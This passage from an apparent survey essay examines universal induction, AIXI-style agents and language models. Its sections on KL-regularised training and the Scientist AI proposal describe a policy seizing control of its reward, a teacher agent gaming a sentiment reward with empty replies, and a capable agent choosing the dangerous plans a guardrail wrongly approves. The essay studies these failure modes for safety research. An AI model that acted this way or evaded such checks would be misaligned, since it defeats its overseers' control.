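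Ordinary text does not come from random programs, so the argument is weaker for language models. Genewein and colleagues point out that internet text implies a very broad range of tasks, and that pretraining on it may approximate universal compression better as models grow, but they concede that the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. Wan and Mei go further in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), presenting a theorem that a sufficiently trained language model's next-token probabilities approximate Solomonoff's. But their proof builds a substitute for Solomonoff's prior out of the model's own probabilities. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim write in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) that a later version makes explicit the assumption that this substitute is already close to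 the real prior, which is most of what the theorem was supposed to establish.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that a program could do much better than a universal predictor with the same background information only if it had information about the data that the background does not contain. A design method that starts from that background and adds only a little code and some random numbers is very unlikely to produce such a program. This limits how far a network can surpass the universal predictor, but the network could still be much worse.

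### Do networks favour simple functions?

Solomonoff's predictor generalises well because it gives simple programs more weight, but a network has no such weighting built in. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible rules for answering yes or no to each of the 128 seven-bit strings, and hardly any of them have a pattern. A learner that gave these rules equal weight could fit every training example and still do no better than chance on new strings.

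Networks do better than this, and Ebtekar and Cohen cite several studies that attribute the networks' success to a bias towards simplicity. In one, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues found that a network's architecture favours simple functions even before training, strongly enough to offset the much larger number of complicated functions.

A preference for simple functions doesn't guarantee that training finds the simplest one that fits the data. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods could not find it from a random starting point.

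Simplicity for a network may also differ from simplicity for a Turing machine. The architecture acts like the reference machine, and Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

Size is another difference. Solomonoff's method counts every bit of a program, and a network's weights are part of its program. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports that large pretrained models compress data well but do worse than standard compression software once the model's size is included. A model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each adds 14 gigabytes to the compressed size of any data. This matters less if the same model compresses far more than 14 gigabytes of data.

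### Good on average, bad in rare cases

No real network reaches the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much a small shortfall can matter. Let η be the network's extra loss on a whole sequence, in bits, averaged over the training mixture. On a source with share *w*, the network's total squared error is at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

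For a source that supplies one sequence in a million, the bound is about 22 for an exact predictor (η = 0) and about 11,000 for a predictor with η = 0.01.

Li and Teng prove that errors of this order can occur. Suppose the mixture produces a certain opening passage in one out of a million binary sequences, and the network's next 10,000 predictions after that passage are replaced with fair coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only in one sequence out of a million, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. But if a source always begins with that passage and then follows a fixed rule, all 10,000 predictions are no better than chance. The extra error still stays proportional to η when averaged over sources according to their shares in training. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why models can score well on benchmarks and fail badly on rare tasks. It also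 gives developers a reason to add training data for tasks that are rare but important.

Zenil and colleagues tested how well 26 versions of language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predict streams of digits that a known set of programs could generate. They compared each model with a crude method that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A Bayesian mixture that gives this method a weight of 0.10 can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the counting method, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

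Zenil and colleagues conclude that language models do not estimate Solomonoff induction. Their results support this for most of the models they tested. But over 256 digits, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind the counting method, as would a mixture that gave that method a weight between about 1/130 and 1/8,000. Streams like these may also be rare in the models' training text, and Li and Teng's theorem allows large errors on rare sources even when average loss is low.

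Such errors matter more for an agent, because its actions determine which predictions it needs. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that a planner tends to choose courses of action whose results its predictor overestimates. If a course of action appears in one training episode out of a thousand and the agent always chooses it, the extra error can be a thousand times larger than in training. This factor sometimes multiplies the factor 1/*w* for a rare task. If the course of action never appears in the training data, a low training loss guarantees nothing about its results.

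Suwandi applies this to Golden Handcuffs, Ebtekar and Cohen's cautious agent. Over a limited number of steps, a more conservative threshold can ensure that an approximate version of the agent hands control to its mentor whenever the ideal agent would. But Suwandi gives a counterexample in which two agents make the same decisions about handing over control, but only one avoids a particular event.

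### A universal agent that predicts only reward

Prediction can take over much of AIXI's planning as well. Self-AIXI already replaces AIXI's search through plans with predictions of its own behaviour, but it still needs a model of its environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove that model too. Their agent, AIQI, works as follows:

1. It records the total discounted reward that followed some of its earlier actions. It has to wait a fixed number of steps before it knows each total.
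2. It uses a Bayesian mixture of programs to predict, from its history, the total reward that would follow each action now available.
3. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best achievable. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, counting the next 66 rewards and acting at random once in a thousand steps is enough. The theorem requires the mixture to include the correct prediction of the rewards AIQI's own behaviour will bring, and that behaviour depends on the mixture. Reflective oracles can satisfy this requirement. The same proof method also removes some unjustified assumptions from an earlier theorem about Self-AIXI.

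AIQI can do badly when it learns from someone else's actions. Suppose a chess move wins only with a precise follow-up, and the players in the recorded games always miss it. AIQI learns that the move usually loses. AIXI, which learns how the game works, can predict that the move would win if it played the follow-up itself.

Kim and Lee's result matters for safety because it means that an agent can become nearly optimal without a separate model of the world that people could inspect or restrict. A program that predicts rewards may still simulate the world internally, so AIQI could predict that tampering with its reward would increase it. Because AIQI never stops taking random actions, it will eventually try every short sequence of actions, including fatal ones. Genewein and colleagues leave open to what extent language models implicitly learn to make decisions when developers train them with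 reinforcement learning.

### Limiting how far training moves a model

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model more useful. To keep it from pursuing high reward in bizarre ways, they penalise it for moving too far from its pretrained version. Cohen and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that all the most advanced language models relied on this method. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy β, it is

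$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log_2\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)}$$

where *x* runs over the possible sequences of actions. It measures how many bits of evidence, on average, π's behaviour would give an observer that it came from π instead of β. If the two policies are identical, it is zero. If π sometimes does something that β never does, it is infinite.

This is a strong safeguard if β is a person we trust. But a pretrained model only imitates people, and the divergence between the two depends on the direction we measure it in. Suppose people never do some terrible thing, while the model does it with probability one in a million. The divergence of the people from the model, which pretraining reduces, is about 0.0000014 bits, but the divergence of the model from the people is infinite. A new policy can therefore stay very close to the model and still do things the people never would.

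A good Bayesian imitator has to give such behaviour some probability, because it cannot be sure what people would do in a situation unlike any in its data. It spreads its probability over many possible responses and gives more to the simple ones. Suppose that after some new event, the people would carry on as before, but the imitator gives a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, to a simple policy that seizes control of the reward.

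| Chance that the new policy seizes the reward | Divergence from the imitator (bits) | Divergence from the people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | Infinite |
| 50% | 9 | Infinite |
| 100% | 20 | Infinite |

A thousand samples from the imitator would almost certainly not include this behaviour. Reinforcement learning, however, can search for it and make it certain with a total KL divergence from the imitator of 20 bits. If the policy then takes another thousand actions, the divergence averages only 0.02 bits per action.

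Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior. Let *E* be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let *U* be the utility function the agent maximises.

1. Take any program that predicts the people's behaviour. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until *E* happens and afterwards follows a policy that is nearly optimal for *U*.
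2. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits, the length of the code that recognises *E*, calculates *U* and searches for the policy.
3. Until *E* happens, both programs predict exactly the same things, so no amount of data can shift the odds between them.
4. When *E* happens, the imitator must therefore give the nearly optimal policy a probability of at least about 2^−Δ.

The divergence between that policy and the imitator is then at most about Δ bits, no matter how safely the people behaved or how long the agent acts. A utility function that only adds up rewards takes very little code, so it contributes little to Δ. The search also needs a numerical threshold for when a policy is good enough, which may take more bits to specify.

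More training data helps very slowly. As the data grow, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but its complexity increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. For example, the arrival of a particular round-numbered time step is always new and often easy to describe. An agent could imitate people until that time step and save all its permitted divergence for afterwards.

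Limiting total variation distance instead would not necessarily help. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral's base version played the student. A separate model, DistilBERT, rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the agent received this rating as a reward between 0 and 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The agent could diverge from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) per conversation.

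With 20 nats, the agent learned to give empty replies. The student then usually did the same, and DistilBERT rated each empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, so that more replies, and therefore more rewards, fitted into the conversation. It used most of its allowance in the first few turns, because once the replies were empty, the base model also predicted empty replies. With 10 nats, the agent could not ensure that the student's replies would be empty, but it used almost all of its allowance trying to.

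With an allowance of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. When they doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total allowance the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should consider the total divergence, because behaviour can change completely even when the average divergence per token is small. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they used as a judge, rated the original Mixtral above the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons.

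Silence in a chat is harmless, and Mixtral is far weaker than current models. The researchers also enforced a fixed allowance for the whole conversation, which they consider more robust than the usual per-token penalty. The experiment supports the claim that a predictor gives simple behaviour enough probability for reinforcement learning to exploit. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies tend to be simple, because the agent's silence was simple for other reasons.

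Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the deferring imitator instead. With high probability, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy diverges from the imitator at least as much as from the demonstrator, and anything the demonstrator would never do becomes impossible. However, the agent must sometimes defer as well, and it may never do much that people would not do themselves. Nobody knew how to approximate such an imitator efficiently when the paper appeared. Cohen and colleagues thought a group of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitated to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic.

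The theorem depends on AIXI's universal prior, which includes programs that change their behaviour after a new event, and on an agent that seeks reward strongly enough to find them. Its proof also assumes that the imitator has unlimited computation. The experiment needed Mixtral only to give simple behaviour a non-negligible probability, as the universal prior does.

### A predictor that pursues no goals

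*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the predictor and leaving out the reward-seeking agent. In the proposed "Scientist AI", a world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Unlike a pretrained language model, the system would try to explain why people say and do things instead of imitating them. Bengio and colleagues want to use it to speed up research, help people build more advanced AI safely, and check the plans of other AI systems. To check a plan, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability was too high.

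A predictor can affect what it predicts. A published election forecast may change how people vote, so a system rewarded for accuracy could benefit from making self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. They would also ask the system about hypothetical worlds in which it does not exist or has no influence. They expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to that solution.

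Li and Teng's theorem gives a reason to doubt that last point. A system can be very close to the best solution on average and still be badly wrong in rare situations, such as a new kind of catastrophe. Shaw and colleagues' result also suggests that training may miss the best solution even when the objective favours it.

Someone could also turn a goal-free predictor into an agent just by adding a planner like AIXI's. Bengio and colleagues recognise that some people may build dangerous agents on purpose, which is one reason they want a guardrail. Christiano's worry about simulated civilisations in the universal prior also remains, although Bengio and colleagues argue that their system's prior will favour honest theories without hidden agendas.

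The guardrail has a further weakness when it checks a capable agent. Suppose the agent considers 100,000 plans, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and the guardrail approves every safe plan but also 1% of the dangerous ones, so ten dangerous plans get through. If the agent picked an approved plan at random, it would choose a dangerous one about 0.01% of the time. But if those ten plans offer the most reward, the agent will choose one of them every time. Bengio and colleagues want their system to report its uncertainty, so the guardrail could also reject any plan for which it reports high uncertainty. That would stop more of the ten, but not the ones it wrongly approves with confidence, and it would block many useful plans too.
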